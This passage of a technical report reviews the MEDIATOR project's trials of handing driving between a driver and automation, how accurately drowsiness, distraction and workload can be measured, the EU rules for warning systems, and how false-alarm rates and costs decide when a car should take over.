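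*Reinforcement learning for switching control of semi-automated vehicles with driver fatigue*, Ugurlu's student project at Delft University of Technology, takes a more mathematical approach. It treats the choice as a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, the actions possible in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each result. The states include bands on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Scores of 1 to 4 count as alert, for example, and 6 to 7 as signs of sleepiness. A learning algorithm looks for the actions that bring the most reward over time, which suits the problem because a handover that helps now can lead to a more dangerous one later. MEDIATOR's prototype car used simpler logic.

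The driver sees a picture of a road that shows the current mode, the next one and a countdown to the change. In the fullest version, the lighting in the car also changes color with the mode, and the car can vibrate the seat belt or inflate a cushion in the seat. The driver accepts a proposed change by moving a lever.

### A drowsy driver with an exit ahead

Suppose someone is driving by hand on a highway at 100 km/h, 20 km before their exit. With invented times, the system might work like this:

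1. The driver monitoring detects growing drowsiness and predicts that the driver will be unfit in 6 minutes.
2. The map shows highway as far as the exit, which is 12 minutes away. Traffic and weather are fine, so Driver Standby is available now and has a time budget of 12 minutes.
3. The driver would become unfit before reaching the exit, so the decision logic recommends switching to Driver Standby. The driver moves the lever and the automation takes over.
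4. The driver still has to be ready to take over, so the car tries to wake them with a message, a sound and a vibrating belt.
5. Before the exit, the system checks the driver again. A driver who is fit gets a takeover request. One who isn't gets an instruction to rest, and the warnings become stronger if there is no response.

The handover in step 3 gives the driver 12 minutes, which may be enough for someone who is bored. But someone who has been awake all night needs sleep and could be even drowsier at the exit. It would then be safer to use the first 6 minutes to find a rest area, while the driver can still park. So the system has to plan for when the automation's time runs out, as well as compare whether the driver or the automation is fitter now.

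According to SWOV's *Mediator system and functional requirements*, which covers this problem, the challenge when a driver is briefly out of the loop is to restore the driver's fitness and to make sure that either the driver or the automation is always fit enough to drive.

### What ran live in the road trials

The project used two prototype cars. The first, a right-hand-drive Jeep, had a professional driver on the right and the participant on the left, behind a dummy steering wheel and pedals. This let participants experience modes that no real car could offer, but they couldn't affect where the car went. The second was a real Level 2 car that participants drove themselves.

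| | Italy, 16 people | Sweden, 50 people | Sweden, 7 test drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Professional driver | Professional driver | Participant with real Level 2 automation |
| Distraction | Simulated | Live, from an eye tracker | Live, from a camera |
| Drowsiness | Simulated | Experimenter triggered warnings by hand | Live camera estimate, but no drowsiness scenario |
| Availability of automation | Preset | Preset by location | Live |
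| Decision logic | Mostly scripted | Mostly scripted | Live, in a simple form |
| Display | Full | Full, after revisions | Simplified |

No trial combined a complete live system with automation that could take over from an unfit driver. The Jeep could appear to take over from a drowsy or distracted driver because a person simulated its automation. The other car ran the whole system live, but its Level 2 automation couldn't replace an unfit driver.

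### Simulations and driving simulators

The team first developed the decision logic in a computer simulation. CORDIS's *MEdiating between Driver and Intelligent Automated Transport systems on Our Roads* lists a study of how accurate the logic's decisions were, but the project's final summary gives no accuracy figure. A simulation can test the logic in many more situations than a road trial can, but it can't test how real drivers respond to the system's proposals.

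Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues, in *Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies*, describe three experiments with people. In the first, participants supervised Level 2 automation in two sessions a week apart. Those who played a trivia game meant to prevent fatigue kept better situation awareness than those who didn't. But neither physiological measures nor questionnaires showed a difference in fatigue between the two groups, so the game may have worked by keeping people engaged. Notifications about hazards also helped drivers notice them, with or without the game.

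The main results reported from the second experiment, on distraction, are participants' opinions. They found the system useful and safe, and said they would be willing to use it.

The third trial, at Chemnitz University of Technology, was mainly a study of opinions. Its participants were 19 to 75 years old, and 49% were women. They tried MEDIATOR in four conditions, and 88% said they would want to use it in a future car. Its average usability score was 85 out of 100. Participants preferred Driver Standby to Continuous Mediation, and thought a traffic jam was a good time for the car to take over. They also preferred automated driving with MEDIATOR to manual driving without it, but this comparison doesn't separate the appeal of MEDIATOR from that of automation.

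In the same experiment, 86% expected MEDIATOR to improve road safety. This measures their confidence in the system, not its effect on crashes.

### Fifty drivers in Sweden

The Italian road trial tested only the interface, on a 46 km route. Its 16 participants rated the interface well but wanted warnings about distraction and drowsiness to become urgent sooner. The team revised some icons and lights before using the same Jeep in Sweden.

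The Swedish trial compared MEDIATOR's interface with a simple one that had no distraction warnings, time budgets or proposals to raise the level of automation. Fifty people, 18 of them women, with an average age of 40, each rode an 82 km route on two different days, once with each interface. Thirteen came straight from a night shift. The experimenters told participants that the person sitting on the right was driving, but asked them to act as if the car were automated.

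The main safety result comes from the first seven minutes, in town with Continuous Mediation. Participants were supposed to watch the road but also had a puzzle on a touchscreen. The system used AttenD, the algorithm with a two-second buffer, to detect when they were distracted. Usable data came from 27 people.

| Median | Simple interface | MEDIATOR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time distracted | 1.12% | 0.67% |
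| Longest distraction | 1.8 s | 1.0 s |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = .02 and .01). CORDIS states that MEDIATOR could reduce distraction by up to 40%, which matches the relative drop from 1.12% to 0.67%. Over seven minutes, this is a drop from about 4.7 seconds to 2.8 seconds. The number of distractions and their median length didn't change significantly.

The warnings may not have caused all of this improvement. The decision logic ran only once per second, which delayed some warnings by several seconds, so many distractions had probably ended before the warning came. Fiorentino and colleagues point out that the time budget and the constant display of the current mode could also have helped, and that the trial can't separate these effects. Participants also had no steering to do, so looking away had no consequences for them.

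The trial also recorded how often the experimenter had to tell people to change mode because they hadn't done it themselves. Each situation had logs for 41 to 44 people.

| Change the participant was meant to make | Simple interface | MEDIATOR |
|---|---|---|
| To manual, after the assistance failed suddenly | 40 | 32 |
| From Driver Standby to Continuous Mediation, with advance warning | 21 | 8 |
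| To Driver Standby, when it became available on the highway | 22 | 7 |
| To Driver Standby, during an urgent task on a touchscreen | 29 | 24 |

MEDIATOR seems to have helped most when there was plenty of time. After a sudden failure, most people still needed a prompt. They had to move a lever to register the change and were in no real danger, so this doesn't show that they would have failed to grab a real steering wheel.

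The last row is the most relevant to adaptive automation. When participants were busy with the touchscreen, the experimenter had to step in more than half the time, even though the car had proposed the change. This is consistent with the concern that a distracted driver may not respond to an offer of help. The comparison with the simple interface is weak for this row because participants had the urgent task only with MEDIATOR.

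MEDIATOR also didn't improve people's actual knowledge of what they had to do in each mode. They were more aware of how long they had until their responsibilities changed, but with both interfaces they made more mistakes about Driver Standby and Time to Sleep than about manual driving.

### Drowsiness in the Swedish trial

A computer estimated each participant's sleepiness from heart rate variability, and participants rated their own sleepiness every five minutes. An experimenter in the back seat used this information to trigger the drowsiness warnings, timing them to avoid interfering with other parts of the test. The results therefore can't show whether an automatic system would have warned the right people at the right time.

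Sleepiness ratings and heart rate measures did not change significantly after the warnings, and sleepiness increased along the route at about the same rate with both interfaces.

Sleepiness ratings fell slightly after the alert that ended Time to Sleep, by an average of 0.57 points on the nine-point scale (p = .04). They fell by 0.68 points in rested participants and 0.26 in those who had worked a night shift. Fiorentino and colleagues conclude that the alert reduced fatigue from monotony but not from lack of sleep. This is plausible, but they found no significant interaction, and only 16 of the 86 usable drives included an alert for a drowsy participant. Sleepiness had also begun to fall before the alert, as the car approached the city and traffic got denser.

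This part of the route closely resembled the example of the drowsy driver near an exit. If participants were still too tired when Time to Sleep ended, the car told them to take a break, but the experimenter asked them to continue because the route wasn't finished. The trial therefore left out the hardest decision, which is what to do when the automation is about to stop and the driver still isn't fit to drive.

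Opinions of the whole system depended on how the team asked. Right after each drive, participants rated the two interfaces about equally for usability, trust and acceptance. When they compared them directly at the end, 71% said they would rather buy MEDIATOR, and 57% thought it was safer, while 20% thought the simple interface was. Older participants liked MEDIATOR less and found it more work, whereas older groups in the Chemnitz simulator were slightly more positive than the younger ones.

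### Seven professional drivers

Seven people who worked as test drivers, six men and one woman aged 27 to 58, tested the live system. Each drove a one-hour route in Sweden ten times. They had the full set of functions for four drives, then one drive without time budgets or proposals, one with proposals for even very short stretches, and four with distraction warnings added. Everyone tried the settings in the same order, so the effects of the settings are mixed with those of practice.

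The system's first prediction of the time budget for each stretch was usually within 20 seconds of the actual time, and the error stayed within about a minute. This is accurate enough for planning a long highway drive. It would be a large error for the takeover itself, since the first request came 30 seconds before the automation's limit, but the system could update its prediction as the car approached that limit.

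The distraction warnings had no measured safety benefit. Drivers were about as distracted with them as without them (p = .58), although seven people are too few to rule out a useful effect. Typical takeover times were also similar with and without a time budget, but they varied more without one.

Drivers complained that the distraction warnings were too sensitive, and one reported both false alarms and missed distractions. Another tried closing their eyes and got no warning. The system also shut down several times, and because of technical problems, only three drivers could rate it after the seventh and eighth drives.

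After the second drive, most drivers said they trusted the system, but such trust carries some risk in a Level 2 car. One driver had started to use a phone sometimes, trusting the car to announce when the assistance would end. The same driver liked knowing there were nine minutes left, because that was time to "quickly look at my notifications". A time budget is useful if the driver is allowed to stop watching, but at Level 2 it can make looking away seem safe. Another driver thought MEDIATOR had no use at Level 2 but might be useful with unsupervised driving.

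### What the project left open

None of the trials measured crashes. CORDIS says that MEDIATOR could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions outside towns in Germany in 2019, but the calculation assumes that it would be 50% effective. If it were 10% effective, the same method would give about 3,500. CORDIS also counts greater use of automation as a safety benefit, but Fiorentino and colleagues say that this would improve safety only if automated driving is safer than manual driving.

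Fiorentino and colleagues call the trial with professional drivers exploratory and advise against generalizing from it. They recommend testing the time budget and the distraction warnings separately, as well as together. They also suggest putting all the information on one screen, explaining why each takeover is necessary, and adding a sound near the end of the countdown. The timing of requests should be adjustable, because one driver wanted the countdown to start 5 or 10 seconds before the limit, while three others wanted more warning than the standard 30 seconds.

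Work on the idea continued after the project ended. Three researchers who had worked on MEDIATOR, including its coordinator, published the Fitness Plane in 2025 (van Nes et al.). The Fitness Plane requires a safe stop when neither the driver nor the automation is fit to drive, but MEDIATOR's road trials didn't include one.

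## How well driver state can be measured

A car that compares the driver's fitness to drive with its own, as MEDIATOR's prototypes did, has to estimate the driver's fitness from signals that also change for other reasons. A faster heartbeat could come from a difficult junction, an argument on the phone or coffee.

Researchers usually turn such signals into an estimate in the same way. Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2023), in *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers*, recorded heart activity, skin conductance and breathing from 346 drivers in six simulator experiments. Data like these go through five steps:

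1. Software cuts the recording into windows, here of 60, 90 or 120 seconds.
2. It calculates indicators for each window, such as average heart rate.
3. It subtracts the driver's values at rest. If one driver's heart rate goes from 60 to 72 and another's from 80 to 84, the second driver has the higher rate but the smaller change.
4. Researchers label each window with a driver state, based on the task they had set or on the driver's own rating.
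5. They train a program to predict the labels from the indicators, and test it on other windows.

Time windows this long suit states that build up slowly, such as drowsiness. A system that has to react when the driver looks at a phone needs a faster signal, which in practice means a camera.

### Visual distraction

An infrared camera films the driver's face many times a second. Software finds the eyes, estimates the direction of gaze, and assigns it to a zone such as the road, a mirror or the center screen. A timer like the ones in the backup experiments then measures how long the driver has looked away from the road. Gaze direction is the easiest of the four states discussed here to check, because an experimenter can ask someone to look at the glove box and see whether the software identifies the direction correctly.

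Driver state can be measured accurately in good conditions. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 85 studies, most of them published since 2021. One image classifier in the review identified distracted drivers with 99.7% accuracy on one set of pictures and 96.7% on another. But a system that estimated gaze zones with infrared cameras was right only 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the time of day and whether the driver wore glasses.

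A single accuracy figure counts all gaze errors alike, although some matter more than others. A timer that measures how long the driver looks away from the road can ignore one wrong frame, but a reflection on a pair of glasses may spoil every frame for minutes. Mistaking a mirror for a side window may do little harm, whereas mistaking a phone for the road stops the timer when it should be running.

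Head turns also interfere with gaze tracking, since they can hide an eye from the camera. Head position is a poor substitute for gaze because a driver can lower their head and still watch the road, or face forward and read the dashboard.

Wu and colleagues conclude that camera sensing is inherently sensitive to light, head position and covered faces, because the problem recurs with ordinary, infrared and thermal cameras. However, several of the studies they cite for this gave no accuracy figure, so the size of the accuracy loss on real roads is less certain than the loss itself.

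### Cognitive distraction

A driver absorbed in a phone call can keep looking at the road, so a monitor has to use less direct signs of distraction. Halin tested six such signs in the cruise-control experiment described earlier, in which people drove in three traffic conditions, with and without spoken sums.

Three of the indicators came from skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands are more active. Electrodes on the sole of the left foot recorded it in 28 people throughout each eight-minute drive. The signal has a slowly changing level with brief peaks on top, and Halin calculated the average level, the average peak size and the number of peaks per minute.

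The other three measures came from a camera behind the steering wheel, which tracked the gaze of 29 people on the highway part of the route. Road-center share is the percentage of gaze readings inside a rectangle 20 degrees wide and 15 degrees high, centered on the direction that driver looked most often. Horizontal and vertical gaze spread are the standard deviations of the gaze angle in each direction.

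The table shows which indicators changed significantly (p < .05). "Complex traffic" means the condition with roadwork, compared with the lightest traffic.

| Indicator | With mental arithmetic | In complex traffic | With cruise control on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance level | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Size of peaks | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Peaks per minute | Higher | No clear change | Lower |
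| Road-center share | Lower | No clear change | Higher |
| Horizontal gaze spread | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |
| Vertical gaze spread | Higher | Higher | Lower |

Five of the six measures changed when drivers did arithmetic, but cruise control shifted all five in the opposite direction, so it could hide the distraction. In light traffic, the average peak size was 0.16 both for undistracted drivers without cruise control and for distracted drivers with it. A monitor would need data on whether cruise control was on to tell these two groups apart.

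Traffic disturbed three of the indicators inconsistently. The level of skin conductance and the size of its peaks both rose with mental arithmetic, but with roadwork the level fell while the peaks got larger. This makes it hard to treat skin conductance as a simple measure of a driver's mental workload.

As with the lane-keeping results, the road may explain some of the cruise-control effect, because drivers used cruise control more on the highway than in town. This could affect the skin conductance data, which cover both. The gaze data cover only the highway, but drivers may still have used cruise control more on its easier stretches.

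The changes were also small compared with the differences between people. In light traffic without cruise control, the skin conductance level averaged 6.3 without arithmetic and 6.7 with it, while the standard deviation was more than 3. A single reading from an unknown driver is therefore almost useless for detecting distraction. Halin compared averages and didn't build a detector, so the study has no accuracy figure for detecting distraction in an individual.

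### Why the gaze results looked wrong

Halin found that drivers looked at the center of the road less when they were distracted by arithmetic. Over whole highway drives, the share of their gaze directed there fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. Earlier studies had found that cognitively distracted drivers look there more.

Drivers' scattered gaze came from the pauses between sums, perhaps because they were catching up on the traffic they had neglected. Halin first suspected the sums themselves, because people tend to look up when they add numbers, but gaze was more concentrated while drivers were listening to a sum and answering it than between sums. In light traffic, the horizontal spread was 6.6 degrees during sums and 8.1 degrees between them, and the vertical spread was 6.3 and 7.1 degrees.

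Drivers were given a sum about three times a minute and took roughly seven seconds on each, so they were calculating for only about a third of the "distracted" drives. Horizontal gaze spread did not reveal the distraction when measured over the whole drive (p = .880), but it clearly distinguished the sums from the pauses between them (p < .001). A monitor that averages over several minutes could miss the distraction, or even classify the recovery from it as distraction.

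Drivers in Halin's study had a more concentrated gaze with cruise control than without it, but an earlier study that Halin cites found a more scattered gaze at Level 2 than in manual driving. Drivers using cruise control still have to steer, which probably keeps their eyes ahead. A monitor may therefore need a different threshold for each operational level.

Brain activity may reveal lapses that cheaper sensors miss. Cisler, Greenwood and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Relative Strengths of EEG and Low-Cost Physiological Devices*, had 25 people watch a simulated car change lanes by itself. An arrow flashed before each change, and participants had to press a button when its color signaled a failure. The researchers tried to predict reaction times from data recorded in the ten seconds before each failure signal. A low-cost eye tracker and heart monitor weren't sensitive enough on their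 own. Alpha waves, which tend to strengthen before lapses of attention, helped predict reaction times when combined with heart rate variability.

Spotting an arrow shown for 0.15 seconds is a narrow test of attention to the road, so other tasks might give better results. The equipment is a bigger obstacle, because the EEG cap needed conductive gel and an experimenter to prepare the scalp, and participants had to sit as still as they could.

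### Drowsiness

Drowsiness has more visible signs. The eyelids stay closed for longer, and a standard measure is the percentage of time they are closed. Drowsy drivers also make fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car wanders more in its lane. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, many production cars have relied mainly on steering to detect fatigue, often combined with trip length and time of day.

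The car already measures steering, so using it to assess the driver requires no camera or electrodes. But steering stops being informative when lane centering is on, because the car then makes the small corrections and lane position reflects how well the software steers. Steering remains informative when only adaptive cruise control is on. With shared steering, the wheel's movements combine the driver's corrections with the car's. Drivers are especially likely to get drowsy and to have lane centering on during long highway trips, so a car with adaptive automation needs at least one other source of information about the driver.

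Accuracy varies widely among the alternatives. Wu and colleagues cite a simulator study that combined brain activity, facial muscles, pulse, breathing and skin conductance and reached 98.6% accuracy. A video system reached 95.3%. On real highways, a system that used signals including seat pressure and temperature reached 83%.

Another study in the review estimated sleepiness from heart activity on a closed track. It reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that a system scores a random drowsy moment higher than a random alert one. Guessing would give 50%. The results were 78% to 100% for younger drivers and 86% to 94% for older ones. These figures can't be compared directly with the accuracy percentages, because accuracy also depends on how many of the test moments were drowsy.

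### Mental workload

Researchers mostly measure workload through the body's response to effort, such as changes in heart rate and skin conductance. Wu and colleagues cite a study on a real expressway that classified workload with 97.8% accuracy from heart activity, skin conductance and video. The study also used traffic and weather as inputs, so the figure doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from measuring the driver.

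Results from a wristband, an everyday kind of sensor, were much less encouraging. Fernandez-Matellan, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*, recorded the pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement of four men on public roads in a Toyota Prius with Level 2 automation. Software had to sort 30-second windows of these signals into four classes of rising demand: sitting relaxed in the parked car, driving manually, and two classes of tasks with the automation on. Those tasks included looking away from the road, turning the head during a lane change, and reacting to a sudden noise.

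All the tests used data from one man, who drove 26 of the 39 sessions. Nine of his sessions were valid, and the researchers tested the software on seven of them, one at a time, each time leaving that session out of the training data.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The other three drivers | 50% |
| All four drivers | 54% |
| The test driver only | 60% |

Training on the driver's own data seems to have helped, and adding other people's data made the result worse. This is suggestive, but accuracy with his own data had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between sessions, and nobody knows whether the training sets would rank in the same order for a different driver.

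The software was least accurate when demand was highest, which is when an adaptive system would most need an accurate measurement. It recognized 68% of the data windows recorded while parked but only 41% of those with the highest demand, and it classified 26% of the highest-demand windows as manual driving.

Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues also report 88.4% accuracy for telling the parked class from everything else, but their other figures imply that about 20% of the windows were parked. A program that always answered "not parked" would therefore have been right about 80% of the time without any sensor.

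It's also unclear how much of this accuracy came from detecting workload. In a separate comparison, wrist movement alone gave 52.9% accuracy, and the four bodily signals without movement gave 58.2%. Several tasks required particular head or hand movements, so the software may partly have detected what the driver was doing rather than how demanding it was.

### How random splitting inflates accuracy

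The wristband study also shows how a choice made after data collection can produce an impressive figure. A new 30-second window started every 3 seconds, so consecutive windows shared 27 seconds of data.

Suppose researchers put 70% of one driver's windows into the training data at random and test the program on some of the rest. A typical test window then has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) of having at least one of its two closest neighbors in the training data. The program can get the right answer by matching the test window to an almost identical one, without learning anything that would help on a new drive.

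When windows were split randomly between training and test data, accuracy was about 90% with 120-second windows and less than 50% with 10-second windows. Neighboring 120-second windows would share 117 seconds, so much of the same data could appear in both sets, and Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues attribute the 90% to this leak. Longer windows also contain more information, so part of the increase could be real. Only a test of 120-second windows on whole unseen sessions would separate this effect from the leak.

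Random splitting can make the software look more dependable even when it barely changes the average. With 30-second windows, the average was 60.2% with random splitting and 59.3% when the researchers held out whole sessions, but the standard deviation was 6 percentage points with random splitting and 13 with held-out sessions.

### New drivers and new roads

Holding out whole sessions tests how well a monitor works on a new day, but testing it on a new person requires leaving all of that person's data out of the training. Wu and colleagues cite a simulator study that did this using brain activity, heart activity and skin conductance, and reached 82% in estimating mental engagement. That is well below the 98.6% for drowsiness with a similar set of signals, but the two studies measured different states, so the gap has more than one possible cause.

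Comparisons within one study are clearer. Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues cite work on recognizing emotions with consumer wearables, in which models for individual people reached 95.1% accuracy and general models reached 67%. In another study they cite, accuracy averaged 74% across 19 people but ranged from 34.7% for one person to nearly 90% for another. Such a monitor in a car could work well for one member of a household and be useless for another.

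A private car could learn its owner's habits over several weeks, but it would need data on the owner's true state during that time. This approach wouldn't help with a rental car. Subtracting a driver's resting value from later readings is easier, but it corrects only for differences in drivers' resting values, not for differences in how strongly they react.

Most of the evidence also comes from artificial settings. Only 12 of the 85 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed directly studied Level 3 automation. Most of the others used tasks that approximate the demands of driving, or controlled laboratory and simulator tests. Simulators lack the low sun that shines into a camera and the bumps that shake a wristband. Drivers can also fall asleep safely in a simulator, but on a public road someone has to stop them first, so there are few recordings of severe drowsiness in real traffic. Even the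 wristband study was limited to daylight, good weather and off-peak hours.

Participants are rarely typical of drivers in general. Wu and colleagues rated 33 of the 85 studies as having a high risk of bias in how they chose participants, who were mostly young and university-educated.

### No agreed right answer

Researchers need to know the driver's true state to calculate a monitor's accuracy, but for everything except gaze they have only substitutes. These are usually the task the driver was given, the driver's own rating, or another bodily measure, and each can be wrong in a different way. Wu and colleagues found a high risk of bias from relying on such substitutes in 22 studies.

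When researchers label a driver's state by the task, they assume that everyone responds to the task alike. In Halin's experiment, a whole drive counted as distracted although drivers spent most of it between sums. In the wristband study, a sudden noise counted as high demand whether or not it startled the driver.

Ratings require people to judge their own state, often when they are least able to. They also have to be spaced out, because asking a sleepy driver how they feel every ten seconds would wake them up. A bodily measure avoids both problems but can make a test circular. If researchers define drowsiness by eyelid closure and then test a camera that measures eyelid closure, they learn only how accurately the camera measures it.

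Researchers also report different measures, which makes the problem worse. Of the 85 studies, 38 reported accuracy, but only 24 reported sensitivity, the share of real cases a system detects. If drivers were drowsy 5% of the time, a monitor that never reported drowsiness would be 95% accurate but have zero sensitivity.

### What EU law requires of drowsiness warnings

New cars in the European Union must have warning systems for both drowsiness and distraction, but the law requires only modest performance. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), a drowsiness system must warn drivers who reach level 8 on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". It may warn them earlier, at level 7. The system must work on divided multi-lane roads with visible markings, and it switches on above 70 km/h.

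The manufacturer tests the system on at least ten people, who rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes once they start to get sleepy. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it was 7 or higher. For each person, the manufacturer then calculates:

sensitivity = correct warnings ÷ (correct warnings + missed cases)

A system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, or above 35% in a test on open roads. A system that missed 59% of the drowsy episodes in every participant would pass. So would one that caught 90% of them in two people and 30% in the other eight, since its average is 42%. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show statistically that sensitivity would be above 20% for 95% of participants. The European Commission prefers this second option because it is meant to ensure that a system works about equally well for everyone.

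The regulation requires manufacturers to minimize errors but sets no limit on false alarms, which matter a great deal once a car acts on the estimate. It attributes the low thresholds to the indirect measurement of drowsiness, differences between people and the "relative immaturity of existing technologies".

The regulation also deals with unreliable ratings. If a driver's rating goes from 6 to 8 and back to 6 without a warning, the manufacturer has to exclude the test, on the grounds that the ratings are probably wrong. This is sensible, but a driver can also really become sleepy for a few minutes and then recover, and the test provides no way to distinguish this from a rating error.

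### What EU law requires of distraction warnings

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) has required distraction warnings in new types of car since July 2024. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), published before the law had its final number, the car must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. In difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared, the warning may come 1.5 seconds later.

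"Down" means more than 30 degrees below eye level and well clear of the windows. The rule covers a phone in the driver's lap but not one mounted on the windshield. Warnings for cognitive distraction are optional. The system may also switch off while an assistance feature is steering and controlling the car's speed, if that feature has a suitable monitor of its own.

The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, also carries out a spot check. A test driver looks at points in up to 14 zones, such as each knee, the glove box and the center screen, at two different speeds. The check requires only one test driver, who must have no glasses, hat, mask or beard unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise. This excludes several of the conditions that cause trouble for cameras.

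If the car doesn't warn the driver, the tester tries the same point again up to twice, using a different distracted action each time. The car fails only if it gives no warning on the first try and both retests. The European Commission justifies the retests by citing uncertainties inherent in all such systems.

Suppose a system misses looks at random, and the tester uses one point per zone in one lighting condition, for 28 measurements in all. If the system misses one look in ten, the chance of three misses in a row at a given point is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and it passes the whole check about 97% of the time. Even if it misses three looks in ten, it passes 46% of the time. The check is better at finding blind spots, because a camera that can never see the test driver's eyes when the driver looks at their lap will miss all three times.

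Manufacturers also have to submit a list of the system's limitations and results from repeated tests with a representative group of drivers. The law sets no minimum accuracy for these tests. The results go to the approval authority, so a buyer who wears glasses can't necessarily find out how well a particular car would monitor them. In March 2026, a UN working group considered a proposal for an international regulation based on the EU text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

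Informal tests by drivers don't fill this gap. The Tesla tests described earlier measured how long the car allowed someone to use a phone or the center screen. A late alert could mean that the camera had missed the distraction, or that the software had detected it and was programmed to wait. One of MEDIATOR's test drivers closed their eyes and got no warning, which reveals a miss, but a single attempt isn't enough to calculate an error rate. To measure one, testers would have to film many drivers' eyes with a separate camera, in good light, at night and with sunglasses on, and compare the recordings with the monitor's output.

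## Turning an uncertain reading of the driver into a decision

When the car should act depends on the driver monitor's error rate, but also on how often drivers are actually unfit, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how the driver and the readings change after the car acts.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor assesses drivers once a minute for 1,000 minutes, and they are unfit to drive in 20 of those minutes. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 18 of the 20. Its specificity, the share of fit minutes it does not flag, is 95%, so it also flags 49 of the 980 fit minutes. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, about 27%, are correct, even though it classifies 95% of all the minutes correctly.

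False alarms outnumber correct ones because fit minutes are so much more common. Perfect sensitivity would barely help, since it would add only two correct alarms. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 10, and 65% of alarms would then be right. The base rate, meaning how often drivers are unfit in the first place, matters just as much:

| Unfit minutes per 1,000 | Correct alarms at 95% specificity | Correct alarms at 99% specificity |
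|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 15% |
| 20 | 27% | 65% |
| 200 | 82% | 96% |

The same monitor could therefore be nearly useless for rested commuters and fairly dependable for people driving home from a night shift. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes this problem for collision warnings. Collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the detector is good.

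In 2021, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) gives error rates as one reason there is still no such rule. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and an estimated 127 million of them, or roughly one in 1,800, involve a driver impaired by alcohol.

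NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of errors a year. Its own figures imply more errors than that, because 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. If the technology were 99.9% accurate for both drunk and sober drivers, only about 36% of its alarms would be correct. NHTSA knew of no technology that was claimed to come close to that accuracy.

### When acting is worth it

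A car can still be right to act on an alarm that is probably false, if acting costs little and failing to act costs a lot. Let p be the probability that the driver is unfit, and define two costs:

- C_false is the cost of changing the level when the driver is fit.
- C_miss is the extra harm from leaving the level alone when the driver is unfit.

Changing the level has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Changing is better when

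(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a needed change is nine times as bad as making a needless one, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so the car should act on an alarm with a 27% chance of being right. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the car should ignore the 27% alarm but act on the 65% one.

Each possible action has its own threshold. Making the emergency brake more sensitive hardly affects a fit driver, so the car could do that at a low probability of impairment. Pulling over needs much stronger evidence. The right action also depends on when the car detects the problem. NHTSA thinks preventing a drunk driver from setting off would probably work well, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences.

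### How the road changes the decision

The table applies the rule to a car that could take over steering and speed from a driver with a 27% chance of being unfit. The costs are invented.

| Road | C_false | C_miss | Threshold | Take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-marked highway where the automation works well | 1 | 20 | 5% | Yes |
| Traffic moving at walking pace | 1 | 2 | 33% | No |
| Highway roadwork with confusing lane markings | 20 | 30 | 40% | No |

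On the well-marked highway, a needless takeover is mostly an annoyance, while an unfit driver could leave the lane at high speed. At walking pace, an unfit driver can do much less damage. In the roadwork, an unfit driver is dangerous, but so is automation that might follow the old markings.

C_miss includes only the harm that a takeover would prevent. If the automation would do no better than the unfit driver, C_miss is 0 and the threshold is 100%. The car then needs a different response, such as slowing down.

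The reading of the driver is the same in all three cases, but the best action differs. This is the clearest formal reason for setting the level of automation based on the driver and the road together.

The hard part is deciding how many needless takeovers are as bad as one missed sleeping driver, but a rough number is often enough. If C_miss on the highway were 10 instead of 20, the threshold would rise from 5% to 9%, and the car should still act at a probability of 27%. The exact number matters most when the probability is close to the threshold.

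Combining the two kinds of information is not new. According to the Volpe Center, a US government transportation research center, the SAVE-IT program planned to adjust collision warnings based on the driver's distraction and intentions and on the demands of driving. The aim was to warn of immediate threats without an annoying number of false alarms.

The road also affects p, because drivers are more likely to get drowsy on a long, monotonous highway at night than on a short trip through town. A system can allow for this by starting from a higher base rate on such highway drives. But if the monitor already uses the time of day or the type of road to estimate drowsiness, adjusting for them again would count the same evidence twice.

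### Whether 27% really means 27%

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Of the minutes when the monitor gives a 27% probability that the driver is unfit, the driver should be unfit in about 27%. A monitor can be good at telling drowsy drivers from alert ones without being calibrated.

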